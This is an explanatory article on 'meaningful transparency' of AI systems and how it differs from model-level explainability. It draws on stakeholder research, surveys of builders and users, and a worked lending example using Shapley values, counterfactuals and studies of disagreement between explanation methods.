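# Meaningful transparency of AI systems: how contextual and social explanation differs from technical explainability

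## What meaningful transparency is and how it differs from explaining a model

Meaningful transparency is information about an AI system that a particular person can understand and use in their own decisions or actions. The idea took shape in the late 2010s, partly as a criticism of explainable AI, the technical field whose methods show how a model turned its inputs into an output. Such a model-level explanation can be accurate and still leave someone who has just lost a benefit without any idea what to do next, because much of what they need to know lies outside the model, including what the system is for, whose data went into it, and who can change the decision.

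### Models, features and black boxes

The model is the part of an AI system that calculates an output, such as a score or a category, from data about a new case. Developers fit it to past examples, and it receives the data about each new case as features. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, defines a feature as a "measurable property of an object or event", with a note that the algorithm will not go back to the object or event itself. Anything the developers did not record in a feature therefore has no effect on the output. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) gives the example of an early-warning system that predicts, partly from students' knowledge of physics, whether they will pass the final exam. If no feature records that a student spent half the term in hospital, the prediction will be the same as for a healthy student with the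 same results.

A person can check a small model by hand, following each step from the input data to the decision and seeing how much weight each feature carried. This property is called simulatability, and a model simple enough to have it is called interpretable. A large neural network passes its inputs through millions or billions of numerical weights, hardly any of which means anything to a reader on its own, so engineers call it opaque, or a black box. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) builds on a scheme by the researcher Jenna Burrell that includes two sources of opacity besides complexity. Companies and states keep systems secret on purpose, and most people lack the training to read what these organizations do publish.

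Researchers have developed post-hoc explanations for opaque models, which they produce by applying a separate method after the model has given its output. The method might, for instance, rank the features that mattered most. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that such techniques help people understand how a system behaves, but the algorithm stays as opaque as before. This is why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high.

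### Three words that overlap

Writers in this field define the same terms differently enough to mislead readers. Explainability commonly means being able to present an AI system's behaviour in a way that humans can understand, while interpretability usually means that the model is simple enough to follow directly. But NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework that the agency is now revising, uses transparency for "what happened" in the system, explainability for "how" the system arrived at a decision, and interpretability for "why", including what the output means to the user. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* uses transparency mainly to mean disclosing technical properties, which is close to what others call explainability.

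The wider sense of transparency is the better one because it fits both ordinary speech and the standards. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain starts from the dictionary, where a transparent object is one that people can see through and a transparent process is one that people can inspect and justify. Opening up the model mostly serves the first of these meanings. The ISO/IEC taxonomy divides information about an AI system into four levels: its context (effects on workers, consumers and the environment), the system (intended purposes, limitations, uses to avoid), the model (features, algorithm, how the developers built it) and the datasets (their origins and biases). The model is only one of these levels, and ISO/IEC (2025) covered explainability methods in a separate technical specification, published two months before the taxonomy.

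Larsson and colleagues also treat explainability as one facet of transparency, alongside the form an explanation takes, people's ability to understand it, and the legal limits on disclosure. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) more bluntly call explainability "only a subset of AI transparency".

### How the phrase took on its meaning

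An early use of "meaningful transparency" comes from research on social media moderation, where most of the people asking for explanations had never heard of explainable AI. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, Myers West and colleagues, 2019) examines 380 reports that users sent to an advocacy website between 2015 and 2017, after a platform had removed their posts or suspended their accounts. In 108 of the reports, the user did not know which content had led to the sanction. Only half of the users felt confident that they understood what the platform had done, and 214 offered their own theories about its motives. The owner of one Facebook page was told only that a post contained "malicious or misleading content", and had to guess whether it was an item on American politics or one on a Chinese plan for a global power grid.

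These users had chosen to complain, so the proportions can't be generalized to all users. The reports are better evidence of what people want to know after a decision goes against them. Suzor and colleagues summarize this as which content broke the rules, how the platform found it, who made the decision and why. The answers may well involve an algorithm, but a user who asks how the platform found a post wants to know whether software, another user or a government flagged it, and would learn little from a description of the classifier.

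Platforms had begun to publish statistics instead, such as the number of posts removed and accounts suspended. After years of these reports, critics were still dissatisfied. The digital-rights group EFF, where one of the study's authors worked, likewise complained that the percentages in Facebook's reports give a rough idea of how much the company removes but no idea why. Suzor and colleagues argue that transparency has to be "targeted" to be meaningful, which means accounting to somebody in particular. Different people therefore need different information. A user needs a notice about one post, while a researcher looking for bias needs detailed data on a great many decisions, because no single notice can reveal a pattern.

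David Heald, who studies public finance, had already named the problem with those statistics in his 2006 chapter *Varieties of Transparency*, which separates nominal from effective transparency. *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022) restates the distinction. An organisation achieves nominal transparency when it complies, or appears to comply, with disclosure rules but the information doesn't reach its audience. Effective transparency requires an audience "capable of accessing, understanding, and using the information". Nominal transparency can rise while effective transparency falls, and Heald calls the gap between them a transparency illusion. His example is British public accounts. The United Kingdom scores highly on international indices of fiscal openness, yet by his account the Treasury spent decades trying to keep public-private partnerships off the government's balance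 sheet while denying that this was the motive. A count of published documents would not have revealed this, nor would it reveal whether an AI system with long technical annexes is effectively transparent.

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky applied the term "meaningful transparency" to AI systems in general. For them it means useful and actionable information that fits the literacy and needs of a specific stakeholder. This may be the system's purpose, the measure it optimises, the origin of its data or the name of whoever is responsible. They also warn that too much transparency wears people out and that badly designed transparency gives them an illusion of control. Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, found that some authors defined the term by the kinds of information an organisation should release and others by how useful the release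 is to its audience. They prefer the second definition but object that nearly everyone treats the audience as individual users. The public should settle some questions about a welfare or health system collectively, and sending each claimant a notice does not help with those.

The fullest definition so far comes from Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. Their subject is AI in public services, from parking fines to benefits. Most work on AI explanation, they argue, is technical (lay people cannot follow it), narrow (it covers the inside of the model) and disconnected from any chance of changing anything. They call a transparency meaningful when it meets three conditions together:

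- **Someone can technically produce it.** They think it unlikely, for instance, that anyone will give a precise account of which inputs or parameters led a large language model to choose a particular word. Other explanations are possible in principle, but privacy, a supplier's commercial secrets or a shortage of skilled staff stands in the way.
- **It relates to lived experience.** It deals with what matters to the people under decision, in terms that people with different levels of literacy can follow, and without swamping them.
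- **It supports action.** A person might correct wrong data, contest the outcome, leave for another service, or discover that others have had the same treatment and organise with them. Where no such route exists, more information does little. They quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni: transparency "has limited consequences when the choice is nil".

The same disclosure can pass this test for one group and fail it for another. Most individuals find a freedom of information request baffling, whereas a committed citizens' group can use one to get exactly what it wants. The conditions are a conceptual proposal drawn from earlier literature. They give a designer good questions to ask, but only trials could show whether residents then act on the answers.

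### Where it parts from explaining the model

While a model-level explanation describes the model, meaningful transparency covers the whole arrangement of people and software around it: the organisation that built the system (the provider), the organisation that uses it in its own work (the deployer), the staff who read its output, the data and target that someone chose, and any route for appeal. Disclosure on this scale is called contextual transparency. A related idea, social transparency, means showing users what other people did with the system's earlier outputs.

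Technical explanation and meaningful transparency also differ in their usual audiences. Explanation methods have mostly served the people who build systems, and the builders Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed cared chiefly about accuracy and debugging. Meaningful transparency has no default audience. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that an explanation in clinical terms can be meaningful to a doctor but much less so to the patient, who is the affected person (the one the decision is about).

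The purpose of an explanation changes with its audience. An engineer reads one to find a fault, while an affected person often wants to know whether the decision was right, which is a separate question from how the model produced it. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, point out that explaining a decision does not in itself justify it or protect anyone from its consequences. If a model marks people down for their postcode, even a perfectly accurate explanation does not show that the rule is fair.

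Meaningful transparency and model-level explanation also differ in what counts as success. A model-level explanation succeeds when it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, and an engineer can in principle check this without consulting any readers. Meaningful transparency succeeds when the recipient has understood the information and can act on it. Felzmann and colleagues apply this second standard to the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They argue that an explanation should be evaluated from the perspective of the individual who demands it. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the quoted phrase.

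Whether an explanation is faithful to the model matters to everyone who relies on it, not only to engineers. Suppose an organisation tells people that it turned them down because their income was too low. They understand this, find better-paid work and apply again, but they are rejected again because income had hardly counted in the model. The explanation was clear and gave them something to do, but it misled them. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, warn that post-hoc explanations can satisfy their audience without any grounding in the actual decision process. Experts can be misled too. Larsson and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which data scientists put too much trust in visual explanations and failed to notice when the models went wrong. The two kinds of account therefore complement each other. Without the model-level work, nobody can tell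 whether the useful explanation is true, and a faithful printout of every weight in the model would be only nominal transparency, because no applicant could read it.

### An invented lender

In a hypothetical case, a lender offers small phone contracts. Its model scores each application, partly on how long the applicant has lived at their current address, and staff see the score when they decide. The lender refuses an applicant who moved house a year ago.

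A model-level explanation might be that the applicant's short time at the address lowered the score. Even if this is faithful to the model, the applicant cannot undo the move and still does not know whether the lender has the right date for it, why a year at one address should matter for a phone bill, whether anyone looked beyond the score, or whom to ask for a second look. Most of those answers are in the lender's records and procedures, so an explanation method that examines only the model will not find them. The reason for the move may not be recorded anywhere. If the applicant moved to take a steadier job, even the most accurate explanation of the model will not mention the job, because the feature records only a length of time.

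## Working out who needs an explanation and what they will do with it

The refused applicant wanted to know whether the lender had the right date for the move and whom to ask for a second look. Anyone planning an explanation needs to find out such things before picking a method, and can do so in five steps:

1. Name the audience narrowly enough to picture one person, such as an applicant whom the lender refused last week.
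2. Write down that person's question in their own words.
3. Name the decision or action that hangs on the answer. If there isn't one, the person may need a route of appeal more than an explanation.
4. Work out what the person already knows, both about the subject (lending, medicine, recruitment) and about AI.
5. Find out who holds the missing information, and whether anybody recorded it.

Researchers have mostly developed these steps separately, and their methods go wrong in different places.

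### Naming the audience and what it wants

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people around an AI system into five classes: users who work with its output (such as a loan officer), developers, affected people, deployers who decide to bring the system in, and regulators. It lists 29 desiderata, or things these people want, collected from more than 100 publications. Users want a system they can trust to the right degree, developers want to check that it works as intended, affected people want fairness, deployers want their staff to accept it, and regulators want to know who is accountable for mistakes.

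Some of these wishes conflict. A hospital manager who has bought a diagnostic system wants doctors to use it, while the doctors need to know when to ignore it. An explanation written to persuade them to use the system could easily fail to tell them when to ignore it.

The list is more useful as a set of prompts than as evidence. When a publication did not say who wanted something, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class mostly by common sense, and most of the publications merely asserted that explanations would help. Also, a person's wish for an explanation does not always justify giving one. Langer and colleagues give the example of a candidate who asks why they scored badly on a personnel test, when a full answer might let later candidates game the test.

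Their most useful distinction is between a system being fair and people being able to tell whether it is. Explanations improve people's understanding, so they can always help people judge a system's fairness, but they may do nothing to make it fairer. A regulator may learn from an explanation that a system treats older applicants worse, but the system will keep doing so until somebody changes it. This is a good reason to write down the action in step 3, along with the name of a person who can take it.

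For step 4, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough guide. It rates developers as high in technical knowledge and low in knowledge of the field where the system will be used, doctors and bankers as the reverse, auditors as medium on both, and patients and customers as low on both. It also warns against relying on job titles, since a developer who is auditing a model has much the same needs as an auditor. The low ratings for customers need care, because a refused applicant may know nothing about credit scoring but knows more than anyone at the lender about when and why they moved.

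### Choosing the method last

In a stakeholder-first approach, the designer identifies the stakeholders, then their goals (such as getting a decision changed or checking for bias), then the specific question that the explanation must answer, and only then chooses a technical method. Researchers have often done the reverse, inventing a method and then looking for people who might need it.

The designers of an AI system can leave the people it assesses without an explanation, as happened at Portugal's national employment agency, the IEFP. Its system rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for 12 months or more as low, medium or high, and job counsellors use the rating when they assign people to retraining or help with job applications. The counsellors received a feature attribution for each person, which listed the factors that had pushed the rating up or down. Policy officials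 received an audit of bias across the whole system, but the designers made no explanation for the unemployed people themselves.

One of them might well want to challenge a *low* rating, because it could lose them a place on a course they need. The explanations given to the counsellors would be of limited use for this, because they could show which factors had lowered the rating but not how to get it reconsidered or what the counsellor had failed to ask. The counsellors did not clearly benefit either, since the explanations made them more confident in their decisions but somewhat reduced the quality of those decisions.

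Another weakness of choosing a method to suit the question is that it assumes the answer is available. Often another organisation holds it, or nobody wrote it down.

### Finding out who can answer

Brännström and colleagues centre their account on this last step. They describe each role by the questions that people in it legitimately need answered, what those people know about how the process works, and which records of actual cases they can read. A system is transparent to a role when people in it can answer all their legitimate questions about the process from what they know, and all those about particular cases from the records. The legitimate questions come from rights and duties that predate any use of AI, such as a recruiter's duty to treat candidates equally.

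Under their model, someone who can see several of the figures that fed into a decision cannot conclude that those figures produced the outcome if something hidden may also have influenced it. For example, a phone customer who has seen their score, but doesn't know whether staff also relied on a note in the file, can't say that the score was the reason for the refusal.

Brännström and colleagues applied the model to a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers interviewed staff on both sides for more than ten hours, studied the documents, and drew up 24 illustrative questions for five roles: candidate, recruiter, hiring manager, HR manager and appeals assessor. Software scores most candidates, but outside human evaluators score a minority, and the municipality could not tell from the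 output which candidates these were.

Suppose the rejected candidate appeals. They remember the interview and probably picture a single AI interviewer judging the conversation as a whole, so they won't think to ask how each answer was scored. The appeals assessor can read every answer with its score. Two hostile answers got zero, which is understandable, but sixteen competent ones also got low marks. The software scores each answer independently, whereas a human evaluator takes earlier answers into account and might have marked the rest down because of the hostility. The assessor can see that something is odd but can't find out who, or what, did the scoring.

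How the municipality used the tool would matter as much as the tool itself. It could use the software only to screen out people who lacked a mandatory qualification, and have recruiters score everyone else. It could let the software's ranking replace the scores that recruiters and managers used to bring to the selection meeting. Or it could drop the meeting and exclude everyone below a cut-off in the ranking. Brännström and colleagues judged that a recruiter could answer the question "Does this candidate meet the criteria?" in the first case, only partly in the second, and not at all in the third for candidates below the cut-off, since nobody at the municipality would have assessed them. Because the software is the same in all three cases, even an accurate explanation from the provider alone would not show how they differ, and EU law gives the provider and the deployer separate duties.

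The tool would also have made some questions easier to answer. The municipality's selection meetings had left little more than personal notes and rough scores, so an HR manager could not reconstruct how a decision was made. The tool's records made this partly possible. After the assessment, the municipality introduced new logging for informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates the human evaluators had scored. Each of these changes helped people in several roles, so it is practical to trace unanswered questions to their source before writing a separate explanation for everyone.

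This was a single case, the researchers made the judgments themselves, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that did the paid assessment. Their definition deliberately leaves out understanding, so a question can count as answerable for a candidate who can't understand the answer. The model therefore complements step 4 but can't replace it. Somebody also still has to decide which questions are legitimate, and many deployers find that hard.

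### What builders were delivering in 2023

The people who build AI systems have often had to guess what others need. Mozilla's 2023 survey gives a fair idea of how that guessing went, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before the EU's AI Act became law. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky recruited 52 survey respondents and seven interviewees, largely for their existing work on transparency. Only 19 respondents completed all 48 questions, so many of the percentages describe a couple of dozen people or fewer.

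Of the 24 respondents who answered a question about metrics, 92% said they understood which measure their system optimised. But only 68% of the 25 who answered whether that measure matched the system's stated goal thought it did. The rest saw a mismatch or had doubts. A builder in that position could sincerely describe the stated goal and still give the audience a wrong idea of what the system does.

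They thought even less of explanation tools. Of the 19 people who answered, 12 outright distrusted the methods for interpreting a model's behaviour and seven were sceptical or unsure. Some complained of misleading or wrong explanations. Others pointed out that an explanation simpler than the model must lose information, and that experts in the field where the model is used don't always admit when they haven't understood an explanation.

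What these builders delivered also differed widely from what they recommended. They ranked dashboards highly for clients and expert users, but none of their organisations offered any. They often supplied model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, but ranked them last. The survey received only one answer about what they currently gave affected people, which was that such people generally cannot debug a system, although 17 respondents were willing to rate what affected people ought to receive. None of 26 respondents described any way of informing watchdogs, and none was providing information to the general public.

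A missing answer in a long survey doesn't prove that nothing was done, and the questions about recommendations came late, when many participants had dropped out. But the participants had a special interest in transparency, and it would be surprising if their less interested colleagues were doing more. When Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked how, and how much, different stakeholders should be informed, half of the participants didn't answer, and one interviewee called it "the hardest question".

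### Asking the audiences themselves

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked several groups similar questions about generative AI, such as chatbots. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people: 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers.

Participants rated 13 features. A user might see six of them while using a system: a label saying that AI produced the output, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, limits on what the system is for, sources, and the system prompts (the standing instructions that guide its responses). The other seven concern governance: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy information, and a way to seek redress.

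People rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether a generative AI tool they used provided it. Smith and colleagues converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted availability, the percentage who said yes among those who said yes or no. End-users gave the features an average importance of 82 and reported 47% availability, a gap of 35 points.

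| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average gap across the 13 features | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for confidence indications | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The groups hardly differed on importance, which averaged between 82 and 84. Nearly all of the difference comes from availability, where builders reported 65% and policymakers 60%. (The notes to one chart put the average gaps slightly higher, at about 36, 19 and 23, but the order is the same.)

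The gaps for single features are more useful to a designer than the averages. Confidence indications, training data and system prompts were among the largest gaps for every group, so work on these would help everyone. But the gap for privacy information was only 7 points for builders, compared with 25 for end-users, and 80% of builders said this information was available, compared with 66% of end-users. The smallest gap for any group was 4 points, for sources among policymakers. End-users' smallest gap was 20 points, for usage limits.

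Each gap is an average rating minus a percentage of people, so a gap of 35 points is not a percentage, and comparing the gaps between groups is more reliable than interpreting their size. The calculation also leaves out everyone who was unsure. This makes little difference for the features people see when using a system, but 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits were available, and 112 could not say whether information on training data was.

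Availability here also depends on what people noticed. This is useful here because documentation that its readers never find is what Heald would call nominal transparency. End-users who knew of system cards, which describe a whole AI system, rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 among builders. Smith and colleagues attribute this pattern to power, arguing that the features suit builders because builders have the most say over which ones get made. The data fit that account, but they fit equally well if builders know where to look or use tools that show them more, and a survey of perceptions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

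### Same aims, different tasks

The three groups largely agreed about aims. When people picked the two things that mattered most to them in using AI tools, accuracy and the protection of personal data were the most common choices in every group. This agreement is compatible with each audience needing something different, and the study's scenarios help to explain why.

Everyone first read the same low-stakes example, in which a chatbot answers a question about the magnetic north pole, and chose the three additions they would find most useful. All three groups favoured an explanation, sources and an indication of confidence. They clearly differed only on sources, which 72% of end-users chose, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders. Each group then read a more serious example of its own. End-users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share choosing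 usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. Builders picked a model for a customer chatbot, and the share choosing at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers asked a chatbot about transparency standards for a briefing. They did not shift towards governance features, perhaps because they were still judging an answer rather than making a rule.

Some of this shift may come from how the options were listed and worded. The builders' second list omitted the AI label and the system prompts, which left fewer non-governance options. In the headache example, the statement of limits included advice to consult a medical professional, and people may have chosen it for that advice. No group saw another group's high-stakes example, so the study can't show how a policymaker would choose a model or what a builder would want to know about a headache.

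Even so, people in different roles chose similar things when they had the same task, and their choices changed when the task changed. People also agree easily on aims this general, since few would leave accuracy out of a list of six. A builder choosing a model and a person with a headache both want accurate answers, but the builder needs error rates over thousands of answers, while the person with the headache needs a good source for a single answer. The action in step 3 may therefore be a better guide to what someone needs than the job title in step 1.

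The percentages may not apply beyond the people surveyed. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a paid online study platform, and 110 through professional networks. All had to speak English, two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and only 12 lived in the study's lowest income group of countries. According to the main text, most builders came from Prolific, but according to the appendix, they came mainly through the team's contacts, who might be unusually interested in transparency. More importantly for the lender, nobody answered as an affected person, so the 28% does not measure how well refused applicants are served. Chatbot users can usually check an answer or try another tool, but refused applicants can do neither with the lender's score.

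### The lender's four audiences

At the lender, four people have different questions about the same feature, the length of time at the current address. The last column applies step 5, and no two answers come from exactly the same source.

| Audience | Question | Action that hangs on the answer | Who holds the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Do people who moved recently really miss more payments? | Keep, change or remove the feature | The accounts team, which knows who paid |
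| Manager in charge of lending | Which refusals should staff check again instead of relying on the score? | Write the rule for second looks and give staff time for them | The developers, who know where the model makes most errors |
| Refused applicant | Did the lender use the right date for my move? | Correct the date and ask for a new decision | The staff member who can open the application |
| Regulator | Does the lender wrongly refuse some groups more often than others? | Close the inquiry or order a change | The lender, which has the records of all its decisions |

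## Explaining one decision from the model, and what this leaves out

The lender's model fits on one line. It estimates an applicant's log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that they repay divided by the probability that they don't:

log-odds = 1.0 + 0.04 × income + 0.10 × years at address − 0.80 × missed payments − 0.02 × debt

Income is in thousands of euros a year and debt is a percentage of income. The applicant who moved a year ago earns 30,000 euros, has one missed payment on her file and owes 25% of her income. Her log-odds are 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. The lender requires at least 0.80, or log-odds of 1.386, so staff refuse her.

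### Dividing the score among the inputs

A feature attribution, like the ones the Portuguese job counsellors received, measures how far each input moves the model's output from its value at a reference point, usually the average applicant. At this lender, the average applicant earns 35,000 euros, has lived at the same address for 6 years, has 0.5 missed payments and owes 30% of their income. The model gives this average applicant log-odds of 2.0. The refused applicant's log-odds are 1.0 lower, and the attribution has to divide that difference among the four features.

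The Shapley value is a rule for doing this, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players achieves together. Start by knowing nothing about the applicant, so that the best guess is the average output. Reveal her features one at a time and note how far the output moves when, say, her address is revealed. Then repeat this for every possible order of the features and take the average movement. In symbols, if there are n features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in a group S are known, feature i receives

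φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With four features there are 24 orders, and each feature has eight such groups.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on this rule. They also show that the rule becomes very simple for a linear model whose inputs are independent of each other. If the address comes first, it lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to 1.5. If it comes last, after the other three features have lowered the log-odds to 1.5, it lowers them to 1.0. The movement is −0.50 both times because the formula doesn't multiply the address by another feature. All 24 orders give the same movement, so the Shapley value is just the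 weight × (her value − the average value).

| Feature | Weight | Average | Applicant | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | +0.04 | 35 | 30 | −0.20 |
| Years at address | +0.10 | 6 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Missed payments | −0.80 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Debt (% of income) | −0.02 | 30 | 25 | +0.10 |

The four values add up to −1.0, exactly the distance from 2.0 to her score. (Lundberg and Lee print the starting value for the linear case as the model's constant, which would be 1.0 here, but the sum only works from the average output.)

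Averaging over orders matters when the features interact, and even for this model if someone measures the output in probabilities. Revealing her year at the address lowers the probability by six percentage points if it comes first, with the other features at their averages (from 0.88 to 0.82), and by nine if it comes last (from 0.82 to 0.73).

### Asking what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation looks for a change that would have reversed the decision, without using the average applicant as a reference. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

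The phone applicant needs another 0.386 on the log-odds scale. Any one of these changes would be enough: five years at her address, an income of 40,000 euros, a file with no missed payment, or debt cut to 5% of her income. Many combinations would also work, such as three years at the address with an income of 35,000 euros.

Someone has to choose which of these to tell her. The usual advice is to pick the smallest change, but four years, 10,000 euros and one entry in a file have no common unit. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. An applicant about to be promoted would find it easiest to raise her income, but the lender doesn't know about the promotion.

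The income figure of 40,000 euros is also higher than she needs. The arithmetic is correct, but it holds every other input fixed, including debt as a share of income, which a pay rise would lower. If she still owed 7,500 euros, she would pass at an income of about 37,300, nearly 3,000 euros a year less.

### The missed payment that never happened

Now suppose she never missed a payment, and somebody at the lender entered a missed payment on her file by mistake. With the correct figure, her log-odds are 1.8 and her probability of repayment is 0.86, so she passes comfortably.

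The attribution had ranked her address first, and the calculation was correct. The average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, so the reference point already included half of the 0.80 penalty, and the list showed only the other half. If the lender had compared her with an applicant who had missed no payments but was otherwise average, the starting point would have been 2.4 and the missed payment would have come first, at −0.80. Both lists are faithful to the model, but anyone working down the original one would have started with her address, which is correct and which she can't change.

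The counterfactuals were more useful here, since one showed that changing this entry alone would have reversed the decision, which is a good reason to check it. But "you would have passed with no missed payment" sounds like a comment on how she should have behaved, and doesn't indicate that she hadn't actually missed one.

No further analysis of the model would have found the mistake. The model receives the number 1 whether she missed a payment or a clerk mistyped, so a method that uses only the inputs, the weights and the output can't distinguish the two cases. She could recognize the error in a few seconds if someone showed her the entry.

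The same limit applies to three other things that she or the lender might want to know:

- Whether length of stay is a fair thing to use. The weight of 0.10 reflects a pattern among past customers, and it would look the same whether moving house really makes people less likely to pay or the feature mostly picks out young people and tenants. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, warn that most attribution methods measure associations, and that reading them as causes takes assumptions which people rarely state. Data on who moves and why could settle the factual part. Whether the lender ought to use the feature anyway is a question of policy.
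- Whether the target suits the product. The output is a probability of repayment, but repayment of what, and by when? Somebody defined that in the training data. If they used large bank loans, a perfectly faithful explanation would still describe the wrong risk for a small phone contract.
- Who can put the decision right. The formula has no term for the member of staff with permission to edit a file and run the score again.

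In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "traceability" to mean keeping the records an investigation would need. Without some record of where the mistaken entry came from, the lender may struggle to show that it is wrong.

### When methods give different reasons

The lender's attribution is exact because its model is a plain sum. For a neural network or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the number of groups in Shapley's formula doubles with every added feature, so software estimates the values from samples or follows a different rule. LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, makes up cases close to the real one, runs them through the model and fits a small linear model to the results.

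Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. They were bothered when explanations differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

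The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, so features that one method ranked near the top tended to rank near the bottom for the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. They disagreed much less on some images, where LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when both worked with large patches of the picture.

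Krishna and colleagues also report that in 86% of responses, practitioners either settled such conflicts by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to settle them. That figure comes from 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring which explanation matched the model better. So small a sample is weak evidence about the profession, though it is hard to see what a good answer would have been.

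*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found something similar in credit data. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall but ordered them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The "main reason" a lender gives applicants for a refusal would therefore depend partly on which software it uses.

Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users seldom see. A method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the case with, and which made-up cases count as close. The refused applicant's address comes first in one list and the missed payment first in the other only because the lists use different comparisons. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties, one being that they add up to the model's output.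 This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the proof applies only after somebody has decided how to treat absent features. If the inputs are correlated, filling the gaps with typical values gives different Shapley values from filling them with values that fit the features already known. Sarpong and Commey conclude that which method is correct is usually the wrong question, and they want researchers to report these choices alongside every attribution.

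A single method can give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model and the applicant the same and ran SHAP again. The model needs a value for every feature, so the software fills in absent features from a sample of other people, and a new sample gives slightly different values. With a sample of 100 people and a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. This was one of the worse results. On the German credit data, the top feature stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. Explanations were unstable for some high-confidence predictions as well as for borderline cases.

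They recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the ranking changes. That seems right for an engineer, but it isn't clear what a refused borrower should do with several different rankings of the reasons. Summarising the other people in the dataset as a few typical profiles made the results far more repeatable, but it also moved the explanations away from those the full dataset gave, so a lender could consistently get a different explanation from the one it meant to compute.

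The explanation also depends on the choice of model, even when the predictions are the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models, because trees can capture combinations of features that a linear model has to spread over separate weights.

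The 0.5 threshold is a judgment, and such a pair of explanations can both be true, since the two models calculate differently. The finding matters more for how people read explanations, because it is easy to mistake an attribution, which is a fact about one model, for a fact about the person. If the phone lender replaced its formula with a set of decision trees that refused exactly the same applicants, the reasons it gave them might change even though nothing about the applicants had.

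Even the way a developer stores a feature can change the reasons given for a decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that grouped people's ages into bands but left the classifier unchanged. Depending on the set-up, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP attribution.

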